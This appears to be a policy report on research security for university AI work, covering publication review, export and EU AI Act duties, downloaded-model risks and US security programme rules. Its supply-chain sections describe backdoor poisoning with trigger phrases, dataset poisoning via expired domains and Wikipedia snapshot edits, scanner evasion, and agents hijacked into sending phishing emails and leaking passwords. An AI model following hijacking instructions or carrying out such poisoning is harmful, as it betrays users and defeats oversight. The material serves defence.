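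Individual academics often have to judge the risks of their own work, and according to the study it is hard to "foresee and quantify the risks stemming from early-stage research". Checking foreign partners takes a lot of time, and academics do it without a clear picture of current threats.

According to Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*, the study made 13 recommendations, including that major AI journals and academic publishers adopt a standard pre-publication risk assessment, in line with existing ethics reviews. It recommended that Britain's security agencies brief publishers and help them write policies, and that the government work with journals to reduce their bias towards openly available research. It also proposed scrutiny committees within academia to help researchers identify risks.

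Without a shared standard, authors could avoid a single strict journal by submitting elsewhere. But the standard would also have to cover international AI conferences, which British agencies can advise but not command. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. It could not give each paper a serious security review, though a few screening questions might identify the small number that need one.

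### What the British government has done since

The study also recommended that the security agencies publish case studies of threats they had stopped. A December 2025 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, said that public reporting on research security incidents was still limited and that academics and security officials still saw the threat differently.

In February 2026 the government published new guidance for university staff and students on foreign interference. MI5, the domestic security service, briefed leaders from more than 70 universities. The Department for Education's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference* describes a £3 million package that includes a route for senior university staff to report concerns directly to the government. The department also planned an advisory service. These measures mainly concern attempts by foreign states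 to shape or censor research and teaching, rather than decisions about whether to publish a model.

On 30 September 2026, MI5 gave universities a much more specific warning. It said that the China General Technology Research Institute funds research, including work on AI, to improve the espionage techniques of China's civilian intelligence service. More than 100 academics with British affiliations had contributed to projects the institute funded, some perhaps without knowing who was paying. Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026) explains that the warning makes it harder for academics to plead ignorance of this funder, and that helping a foreign intelligence service with activities related to the UK can be a crime if the person ought reasonably to have known that their conduct was likely to help. The security minister reportedly wrote to university heads asking them to end ties with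 the institute (Mondaq, *MI5 Warning*).

A review before publication might have identified the funder in some of these cases, but by then the partners already had the work. This supports checking funders when a project begins, as the alert advises. None of these measures creates the standard review of AI papers that the Turing Institute wanted.

### Which existing checks bind anyone

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The organisers can reject a paper that has no checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. Reviewers can refer worrying papers to ethics specialists, who advise the organisers. NeurIPS also encourages authors to publish their models and code.

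University ethics boards have more power because they can stop a study, but they mainly protect research participants. Under US federal rules, these boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Hale's board might never see her project because it has no human participants. Even if the board did see it, it wouldn't normally consider which armies might use the model.

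Model repositories can restrict access to individual files. On Hugging Face, the most widely used repository, developers can require people to give their details and accept conditions before downloading a model, and can approve each request by hand. This helps developers exclude obviously unsuitable applicants, but it doesn't prevent someone from using a false name or passing on the weights.

Licences can ban particular uses, but to enforce a ban the owner has to discover the breach and find a court with jurisdiction over the user. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama model. Meta's terms banned military use, and Meta said the researchers had no permission, but it could not disable their copy.

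| Check | Who has to comply | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Conference checklist | Authors who submit to that conference | Acceptance of the paper, but not an upload elsewhere |
| Ethics board | Researchers whose work involves people | The study, usually on participants' behalf |
| Gated repository | People who download from that page | Access to that copy |
| Licence | Anyone who accepts its terms | Misuse, if the owner can enforce it |

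### Biological models and data

Security review is most developed in biology, where scientists already had rules for experiments that could make a disease more dangerous. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026, extends this approach to AI. Its examples of risk include using AI in research on pathogens and toxins, and "unrestricted access" to predictive tools that could enable harmful work. Grant holders must consider national and biological security before they share results. UKRI can add conditions to an award and follow up on them during the project.

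This policy goes further than UKRI's general rules, which largely leave decisions about model releases to universities. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* says a new question for grant applicants, planned for early 2026, would prompt them and their reviewers to consider all intended outputs and any unintended uses. A biologist who planned to post a model's weights would therefore have to think about the release before receiving any money. UKRI says declaring a risk won't count against an application, which gives applicants less reason to hide one.

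The US government took a narrower approach in July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for the most dangerous work, including experiments that enhance biological agents in dangerous ways. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the policy covers a plan to create or modify such an agent even if the design came from computational research.

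The policy seems not to cover purely computational research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy aims to clearly separate high-risk research from purely technological work, such as developing models and software. A federally funded team that used a model to design a dangerous agent and planned to make it would be covered, but a team that only trained the model and posted its weights apparently would not. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

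The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to write their own guidance. Around that time, Harvard Medical School still said that NIH's pause on potentially covered research would continue until the agency set its own requirements.

A good reason to focus on laboratory work is that a design on a computer can't infect anyone. Laboratory work also gives governments another point of control. From 13 July 2027, for example, NIH-funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that follow federal screening rules. However, American funding rules can't stop someone abroad who has downloaded a model and has no American grant.

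Some biosecurity researchers want to control training data. They would sort pathogen data into levels by how much it could help a model gain dangerous abilities, and set stricter technical limits for the higher levels. Most biological data would stay open. The approach suits new data best, because nobody can withdraw files that laboratories around the world have already copied. It would also need reviewers who could judge how useful a dataset is for training, which may not be obvious until someone trains a model on it.

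### The EU AI Act and public uploads

Under the EU's AI Act, publishing a research model could create legal duties that developing it did not. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that this exemption covers use within an institution or by a research partner, but not placing the AI on the EU market. A separate exemption for research and development also ends when the AI is placed on the market. Under American export law, by contrast, publishing a model usually frees it from control.

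Much depends on whether an upload counts as placing AI on the market. The Act defines this as supplying AI for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supplier charges nothing. Posting a model on GitHub or Hugging Face could therefore count if the activity is commercial.

Suppose researchers in Boston post a tool that ranks job applicants, along with an online demonstration that Europeans can use. The EU AI Act treats many recruitment tools as high-risk. If the researchers counted as the tool's provider, they would have to manage its risks, document it and keep it secure throughout its life, with fines of up to €15 million for breaches. An open-source licence wouldn't exempt them, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems. The Act would apply even though they are in the US, because it covers foreign providers that supply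 the EU market.

An open-source licence removes only some of the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough indication that a model is general-purpose. The seven-billion-weight university model in the earlier export calculation needed about 8.4 × 10²², just below that figure.

There are decent arguments that ordinary academic uploads don't count as commercial. EU guidance on product law considers how regularly someone supplies a product and what they intend, and it excludes occasional supply by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also regulates public bodies and protects fundamental rights, so "commercial" should cover professional activity in general. That seems too broad for a single upload accompanying a paper, because the word "commercial" would then exclude very little. Their reading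 is more convincing for a company laboratory, or for a university that maintains a popular tool with a business partner.

Wernick and Meding accept that regulators are unlikely to prioritise research organisations. But they expect university lawyers to be cautious, and ICML, another major AI conference, requires authors to comply with the Act. In late 2025 the Commission acknowledged that researchers needed guidelines on the exemptions.

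Wernick and Meding suggest that, for now, researchers could publish a model's weights without an interface, because the duties for high-risk AI apply to complete systems rather than models. But releasing weights is a greater research-security risk than hosting an online demonstration, because the team can shut down a demonstration but can't recall weights. Researchers could also limit the licence to scientific use, but a general-purpose model would then no longer be treated as open source.

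### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The main argument for withholding a model is that a team can publish it later but can't recall it after release. Waiting makes most sense if the possible harm is serious and the team expects to learn more about it. If the team plans no further tests and no one is working on a defence, it will face the same decision later with little new information.

Computer security specialists have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should remain safe even if the enemy steals its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can slow attackers down, but argue that relying on secrecy creates false confidence because the flaws exist whether or not anyone has published them. When outsiders publish attacks, the designers can fix the system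 and others can avoid the same mistake.

Security researchers usually withhold some details at first. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes it after allowing time for a repair. This could work well for a hosted AI model, because its owner can repair the only copy, but less well for open weights, because people can keep the flawed version. Openness also helps only if someone competent examines the system. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open-source code becomes safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

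The comparison with ciphers is useful for defects such as backdoors, memorised records and weak safeguards. It also casts doubt on the Turing Institute's worry about attackers studying tools that detect misuse, because a detector that works only while its design is secret is fragile. But Hale's model is a risk because it works, and outside scrutiny might improve its navigation, making it more useful to a hostile army as well as to a rescue service. The case for openness is therefore stronger for tests and safeguards than for a capable military model.

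Secrecy also achieves little if rivals soon make the same discovery. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the technical advances behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those advances needed less computing capacity than that of eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. Many universities and companies can afford that much, so withholding a paper about such a method might delay rivals only briefly.

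Discovering an idea is cheaper than proving that it works in a large model. Scher reports that many methods succeed in small experiments and then fail at larger scale. A paper that shows which methods work at larger scale could save a rival a lot of expensive testing, even if the rival had already thought of them. Reviewers should therefore consider a paper's results as well as its method.

### How much a release adds

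For most university models, the most useful evidence is a comparison with what people can already get. If drones complete 84 of 100 test flights with Hale's model and 80 with a public one, her release adds little, but it would add a great deal if the public model's figure were only 30. Reviewers should also compare the cost and skill needed to use each model, since one that performs no better could still matter if it runs on a much cheaper drone.

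Comparisons like this one, or Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 against weaker models, cover only the tasks the testers choose. Many small releases can also add up to a large change, even if each looks harmless compared with the one before.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that leading open general models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones. This suggests that keeping a leading model private delayed wide access to similar abilities by months rather than decades. The estimate is a poor guide to specialised university models, where the delay depends mainly on how hard the data are to collect. A rival could photograph diseased potato leaves in one season, but might need years to gather rare radar measurements.

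The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes opening models only when there is credible evidence that developers can effectively reduce the risks. This is reasonable for the most capable models but would be a poor rule for universities. It would reverse the presumption of openness that has governed American fundamental research since 1985, and require researchers on thousands of harmless projects to prove that their work is safe. Reviewers could instead allow publication unless they can name a serious misuse that the release would make much easier. Hale's laboratory could supply most of the evidence for that decision by flying its own drones with the best public model.

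## Checking models, datasets and code taken from others

To build her drone model, Dr Hale would probably download a public vision model, fine-tune it partly on public images and run code that strangers wrote, as most AI researchers do. She might also paste her own code into a chatbot to find a bug.

A downloaded model file could run hidden code when a researcher loads it. Someone could have altered the training data to plant a behaviour. Even if nobody has tampered with the model, it could give unreliable answers or have weak safeguards. If the researcher uses a chatbot that runs on servers abroad, a foreign company receives whatever they type. Running downloaded weights on their own machines removes only this last risk.

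| Risk | Developer's hosted service | Downloaded weights on the laboratory's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden code in the model file | Falls on the service, not the user | Remains |
| Planted behaviour | Remains | Remains |
| Unreliable answers or safeguards | Remains | Remains |
| Prompts reaching a foreign company | Remains | Gone, unless hidden code sends data out |

A laboratory can also use a foreign model hosted by a domestic company. Airbnb does this with the few Chinese models it uses, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. This keeps the prompts from the Chinese developer but does not change the model itself.

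### Files that run hidden code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer, so an attacker can add a command that steals passwords as soon as someone loads the file.

Hugging Face released a safer format called safetensors in 2022, which stores only the weights and no instructions for the computer to run. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files in March 2025. When loading pickle files, PyTorch, the most common software for building models, now blocks functions outside a short approved list by default. This also blocks some harmless models. Of 1,426 popular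 repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader rejected. Some software libraries switch the protection off so their models will load.

Malicious files are rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600 on that platform. They describe two as real-world malware. One of these opened a connection that let an attacker control the victim's computer. It was downloaded 108 times before anyone detected it, three days after upload.

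ModelScan caught 29% of the 41 malicious models, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These common scanners mostly look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can use an unlisted function that does the same thing. Ali and Case's tool runs each model in an isolated process and monitors what it does to the computer, which takes about 12 seconds for a typical model. It can still miss code that doesn't act during the test.

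### Training data that plants a backdoor

Hale's model might pass every flight test but turn away whenever a certain symbol appears on a roof. An attacker could plant such a backdoor by adding altered pictures to a dataset she uses. Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

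Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model normally trained on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also halved and doubled the training text for the two smaller sizes, and they ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

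A hundred documents failed to plant the backdoor, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, they made up a tiny share of the training text:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not protect it.

Few universities train large language models from scratch, so the study's fine-tuning tests matter more to them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when they included a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still did about as well on standard tests, so a laboratory that ran only those tests would have found nothing wrong.

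The study doesn't show that 250 documents could plant every behaviour an attacker might want. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not try to make an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) leak files in particular circumstances. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. A model with 13 billion weights is also small compared with leading models.

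Adding poisoned examples to a public dataset can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and Australian, British and New Zealand security agencies, explains that some huge image datasets are lists of web links. When a linked domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. The agencies say that roughly $1,000 often buys enough domains to poison a dataset, and that $60 was enough for COYO-700M. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the copy people download contains the edit even if volunteers soon reverse it.

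Among other remedies for false information in training data, the agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that this would do little against a backdoor.

### Weak safeguards and slanted answers

The US government has tested several Chinese models for weaknesses that can exist without deliberate sabotage. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a September 2025 evaluation by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails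 and gave away passwords. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

How much each risk matters depends on what the model is used for. Hijacking is a serious danger for an agent that reads web pages and can send email, but not for a model that only sorts photographs of potato leaves. Political slant could ruin a study that uses a model to classify news articles, and a team that tests only in English may not notice it. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

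The US government isn't a neutral judge of these models. NIST published the DeepSeek results with a statement from the commerce secretary that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results also go out of date quickly, although newer tests have found similar problems. In July 2026, American and British government testers found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. US testing of Chinese models is "slow and sporadic", according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security, so a researcher who wants to use a new one may find no official results.

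In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this part of their report vague and suspects that it is true of any AI system. His suspicion is reasonable, since a stranger could poison the web pages that an American company collects for training. But the Chinese government can pressure a Chinese developer directly, which is a reason for more caution with Chinese models, even though NIST's published findings on DeepSeek include no planted backdoor.

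### What each check catches

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a checklist for staff who want to use a public model, and it covers most of the checks below.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity and history | Impostors and throwaway accounts | Hijacked accounts, and honest publishers' mistakes |
| Checksum | A file that differs from the published original | Anything wrong with the original |
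| Safe file format | Code hidden among the weights | Backdoors, and malicious code in separate scripts |
| Malware scan | Recognisable malicious code | Disguised code and backdoors |
| Isolated testing | Code that acts during the test, and obvious bad behaviour | Anything waiting for an unknown trigger |
| Records of origin and version | Models that descend from one with a known problem | Training data that the developer didn't disclose |
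| Licence terms | Uses that the owner forbids | Every technical risk |

A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If the person who compiled a dataset recorded the checksum of each original picture, users can detect whether a picture was later swapped. A checksum can't show that a model was already poisoned when its developer published it.

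Oxford advises staff to run isolated tests on a disposable system with no real passwords, sensitive data or access to internal networks. This limits the damage from anything harmful that the test misses. Staff should also record the exact version they approve, because a link to the "latest" version may later lead to a different model.

Oxford's advice on scanning is weaker. It recommends ModelScan for every model file and PickleScan as well for pickle files, but these were the two least successful scanners in Ali and Case's comparison. Even if they had caught no models in common, together they would have missed at least six of the 41. Oxford also prefers the safetensors format, which is a better defence because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

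The checklist ends with three questions, and a "no" to any of them should pause approval. Staff must be able to trace where the model came from and what it was trained on, show that it passed realistic tests, and name an owner, a version and a review date. Taken literally, the first question would rule out most leading open-weight models, including American ones, because their developers rarely disclose all their training data. Elsewhere in the checklist, staff need only consider whether undisclosed data creates a risk, which is a more workable standard.

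The joint guidance from the security agencies is more demanding. It recommends digital signatures on datasets, a permanent log of every change, and formal certification from suppliers that their data and models contain no known compromised material. The agencies wrote it mainly for government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, which can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't provide this certification. A university can't put that pressure on a company that gives its model away, and a dataset that a doctoral student posted five years ago may have nobody left to certify it. The agencies also acknowledge that filtering malicious material out of web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor".

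Sherman (2025) also finds, in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, that existing practices such as encryption and access controls could deal with many risks to AI data, but not with poisoned data or backdoors in neural networks.

Records of origin are still worth keeping, because people can rename and adapt a model many times. Cursor, an American coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A laboratory that fine-tuned a model like that could be using Chinese weights without knowing it. Chinese models can also derive from American ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying American models' abilities through distillation.

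### Whether bans cover the app, the weights or their descendants

Most of the early bans on DeepSeek applied to government devices. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking access in January 2025, and that the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also imposed restrictions. Italy's data protection authority restricted the company's handling of Italian users' data that month, but this restriction doesn't affect a copy of the weights on a laboratory's own server.

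The Department of Homeland Security went much further in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it made public in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and must remove both from their systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists the department's reasons, most of which concern the hosted service: the servers are in China, accounts collect personal information, and prompts could reveal government secrets. The department also warned that the models themselves may contain malware, but it cited research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are not evidence against weights stored in a safe format and run on an American server.

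It is unclear which derived models the order covers. DeepSeek has released small models that it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own model. The order probably covers a product built on one of these. It is harder to say whether it covers a model that another team fine-tuned on a few thousand answers from DeepSeek, and nobody could identify such a model from its name.

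The order doesn't bind universities that only receive grants. Under the regulations in the eCFR, organisations outside the federal government must remove a banned product only if such an order applies to them as contractors or subcontractors. Those it applies to may have to look for DeepSeek products in their contract work and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A laboratory that analyses data under contract for a civilian agency could therefore have to report that a student used DeepSeek for the job. The order doesn't cover Hale's Pentagon grant.

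The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from using the money to buy such models. Neither recommendation would cover an ordinary research grant.

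State bans can apply to public universities, as in Texas, where the state's list of prohibited technologies covers university devices. Universities can also set their own rules. If a university bans "DeepSeek" without specifying what that includes, its researchers won't know whether they may download the weights, so a policy should cover the app, the weights and derived models separately.

### What a wider ban would cost research

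A ban on the hosted app restricts researchers little if they can run the same model elsewhere. A ban on the weights would restrict them much more, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the leading ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The House committees themselves found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance.

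Some projects could use an older or American model instead. A team that detects crop disease, for example, would probably lose little by switching. But a team repeating a published experiment on Qwen needs Qwen, and security researchers can't look for backdoors in models they aren't allowed to run. Local weights also protect a project if a hosted American model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June 2026.

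A general ban would also be hard to enforce. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* calls the attempt futile because anyone can download the models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, warns that a ban could conflict with free-speech protections, and prefers rules on what the government and its contractors may use. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing is considering its own export restrictions, which could reduce the supply even without a ban. A laboratory that depends on a Chinese model should keep its own copy of the version it uses.

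For most university work, it is sensible to keep unpublished or personal data out of services hosted in China, but to allow the weights in a safe format on an isolated machine. Stricter limits make sense for agents that can use passwords or send messages, and for models that may end up in military equipment. Hale's drone model may end up there, so she has good reason to start from a model whose developers she can question.

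### What the rules require and what they leave to IT policy

Research-security rules cover the data researchers enter into AI models much better than the files they download. Export law, NIH's ban on pasting controlled-access data into public AI tools, and the Justice Department's limits on paid deals can each apply to what a researcher types into a model hosted abroad.

The file scans that the NSTC recommends for downloads do not protect against backdoors. The Pentagon's decision matrix has no factor for the models and datasets a team reuses, and Canada's rule on in-kind support does not make clear whether it covers public downloads.

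University IT policy covers most of the remaining decisions, and Oxford publishes its checklist on its information security website. IT staff can require safe formats and isolated machines, but few could test a vision model for a hidden trigger, and they may never hear about a model that a student runs on a rented server. Funders could help by asking applicants to list the name, version and source of each outside model and dataset in the data management plans they already write. If someone later found a backdoor in one of these, the funder would know which teams to warn, though the list itself wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

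## What universities must set up, and one AI project taken through the checks

Most research security checks work only if somebody at the university knows the rule and hears about the project in time. The US government wants its largest grant recipients to organise this work through a formal security programme. By early 2026, though, universities had firm dates for only one of the programme's four parts, research security training.

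### The American security programme

Prabhakar's 2024 guidelines apply to universities, nonprofit research institutes and federally funded research centres that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money, averaged over three years and measured in 2022 dollars. They do not cover companies, however much federal money those companies receive.

| Part | What the institution would certify | Position in February 2026 |
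|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A programme consistent with NIST's guide for research institutions, within a year of the guide's publication | No final guide |
| Foreign travel | Training every six years for researchers who travel for work, and a travel register for awards where the funder wants one | No final guidelines |
| Research security training | Every senior researcher on federal awards has completed it | Dates set at five agencies |
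| Export control training | Researchers who work with controlled technology have completed it | No certification date |

The guidelines are addressed to federal agencies, so a university has to certify its programme only when an agency writes that duty into its grant rules. Agencies had six months to submit plans and up to six more to implement them, and could then give institutions up to 18 months to comply. These periods run from 9 July 2024, so the last certifications would be due around January 2027.

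No single deadline applies, although many planning memos give July 2026. Each agency starts its own 18-month period, as the law firm BakerHostetler explains in its briefing *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*. In February 2026 universities were still waiting for agencies to introduce the certification, according to the Association of American Universities' summary *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference*.

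UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-154 Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies* describes an NIH policy that would have required large institutions to certify their research security programmes with applications submitted from 25 January 2026. UCSF told its staff that NIH had withdrawn the policy in November 2025 and had promised to develop a central certification process with the NSF and other agencies.

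Even the programme's supporters in Congress seem unsure which requirements are in force. AIP reports that Representative Rich McCormick, who chairs a House oversight subcommittee, told a hearing that NSF guidance from July 2025 required institutions to establish formal security programmes. AAU lists narrower duties in the NSF's notice of that month: training, certifications about talent programmes, reports on foreign funding, and a ban on Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-backed language and culture centres. McCormick added that universities had repeatedly called federal guidance "confusing, inconsistent, or incomplete", and the difference between these two accounts supports their complaint.

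Under *42 U.S.C. § 18935*, using NIST's cybersecurity guide is "voluntary", yet the White House guidelines would have universities certify a cybersecurity programme consistent with it. An agency could probably still make this certification a condition of a grant, since nobody has to accept one. NIST's *Cybersecurity for R&D* lists the guide as an initial public draft, issued in August 2023, and the one-year period starts only when the final guide is published. According to the University of Montana's *Foreign Travel Security*, researchers should take travel training before they go abroad, but the course isn't available yet.

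The guidelines require export control training only for people who work with controlled technology, so most university AI researchers can skip it. If their team later decides to keep its model weights private and so loses its export exemption, they may not know to call the export office.

### The training already in force

The CHIPS and Science Act requires applicants for federal research awards to complete research security training, regardless of the $50 million threshold. Agencies have introduced the requirement one at a time.

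| Funder | Start date | Who must train |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 1 May 2025 | Principal investigators, project managers and anyone who does those jobs in practice |
| NSF | 2 December 2025 | Senior and key staff |
| Agriculture Department | 31 December 2025 | Everyone the recipient employs on the award |
| NIH | Applications due from 25 May 2026 | Senior and key staff |
| NASA | 5 August 2026 | Principal investigators and their deputies, plus co-investigators who spend at least 10% of their time on the award |

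Researchers generally have to complete the training within the 12 months before they apply. The Agriculture Department also accepts training completed in the year before work on the award begins. All five agencies accept a condensed course from the SECURE Center, which the NSF set up in 2024 to help institutions with research security. University of Oregon's *Research Security Training* lists the course at about 30 minutes, which is too short to teach researchers how to classify model weights but may be enough to teach them whom to ask.

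At NIH, researchers certify their own research security training in the biographical sketch that accompanies an application, and the institution certifies the training of those it employs. Researchers must also complete the training before they send NIH later updates about their other funding, according to the University of Rochester's *NIH Research Security Training Requirements*. Since October 2025, NIH has separately required institutions to teach senior staff what they must disclose, and to have and enforce a written policy.

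Some universities use software to enforce the training rule. According to MIT's *NIH Research Security Training and Disclosures*, the university's proposal system returns an error if someone's training is missing or more than a year old, and the proposal can't go forward for approval until they fix it. This is a sensible precaution because a knowingly false certification can make a university liable for triple damages under the False Claims Act.

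The NIH and NSF training rules, like the Pentagon's checks on applicants, can miss a postdoc who trains the model but isn't listed as senior or key staff. The Agriculture Department's wider rule would cover that postdoc.

The binding duties are these certifications, the disclosure rules and any other terms an agency puts in an award. The rest is guidance, including much of what consultants and lawyers recommend. For instance, BakerHostetler advises universities to keep a binder of evidence for each certification, but acknowledges that no rule explicitly requires one.

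Binding requirements also change quickly. New Energy Department rules on conflicts of interest took effect on 17 August 2026 and require researchers to disclose possible conflicts, including foreign ones, when they submit a proposal. The University of New Hampshire posted two interim policies the same day, before it had finished consulting staff. The NSF opened a second round of comments on its draft grant guide in late October, so universities must still follow the old guide while preparing for the new one.

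### Europe, Britain and Australia

Other governments leave universities more room to design their own systems, though some of their laws apply outside their borders. The Council of Canadian Academies' *Research Security in Canada and Foreign Jurisdictions* (2025) compares nine systems, including some selected partly because their rules apply to researchers in Canada. A university with partners in several countries therefore can't rely on its own government's checklist alone.

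In a 2024 recommendation, the EU Council asks universities to assess the risks of international projects, check their partners, train staff and appoint research security advisers. It asks national governments to provide advice, and it asks funders to make applicants consider the risks. These measures bind a university only if its own government or funder adopts them. The Netherlands opened a national advice desk in 2022, and in 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law to screen people before they work with the most sensitive knowledge. The European Commission has consulted on a European Research Area Act, which could make some common research standards legally binding.

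British universities can ask the Research Collaboration Advice Team, a government unit set up in 2021, for advice about a doubtful collaboration, but they normally make the final decision. They have less freedom over whom they admit or hire, because the Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires researchers from many countries to get government clearance before they study or work in certain sensitive fields.

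The British government was preparing a research security strategy in September 2026. Shortly before its expected release, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) reported that a University of Manchester study had found academics critical of the stricter measures. If the strategy adds duties, the government will need to make clear which are compulsory, because a cautious university may treat advice from security officials as an order.

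Australian universities and government officials jointly wrote guidelines on foreign interference and revised them in 2021. Under the guidelines, each university should make a senior person or body responsible, train staff, check partners and protect its networks, in proportion to the risk. The guidelines are not law, but a 2020 law requires public universities to tell the foreign minister about certain agreements with foreign governments or with universities those governments control. The minister can cancel these agreements. The law could affect a contract to build a model with a foreign military university, but not a foreign researcher's download of a publicly available model.

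An advice desk is probably the most useful of these approaches for AI, because a university can ask it about a particular dataset or partner. A general programme can't anticipate every project, but it does ensure that somebody at the university is responsible for asking.

### Who pays

American universities pay most of the cost themselves. Federal grants include money for overheads, but federal rules have long capped the administrative share at 26% of most direct costs. A university that has already reached the cap can't recover a new export officer's salary this way.

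COGR surveyed its members on the cost of the disclosure rules and received 26 responses. The average first-year cost ranged from over $100,000 at smaller institutions to over $400,000 at mid-sized and large ones, with a national total above $50 million. COGR's *Policy Perspective* reports that the average can exceed $250,000 a year, based on an extrapolation from 25 institutions to the 220 largest recipients of federal research money. Spread over 220 institutions, $50 million is about $227,000 each, so the two estimates are similar.

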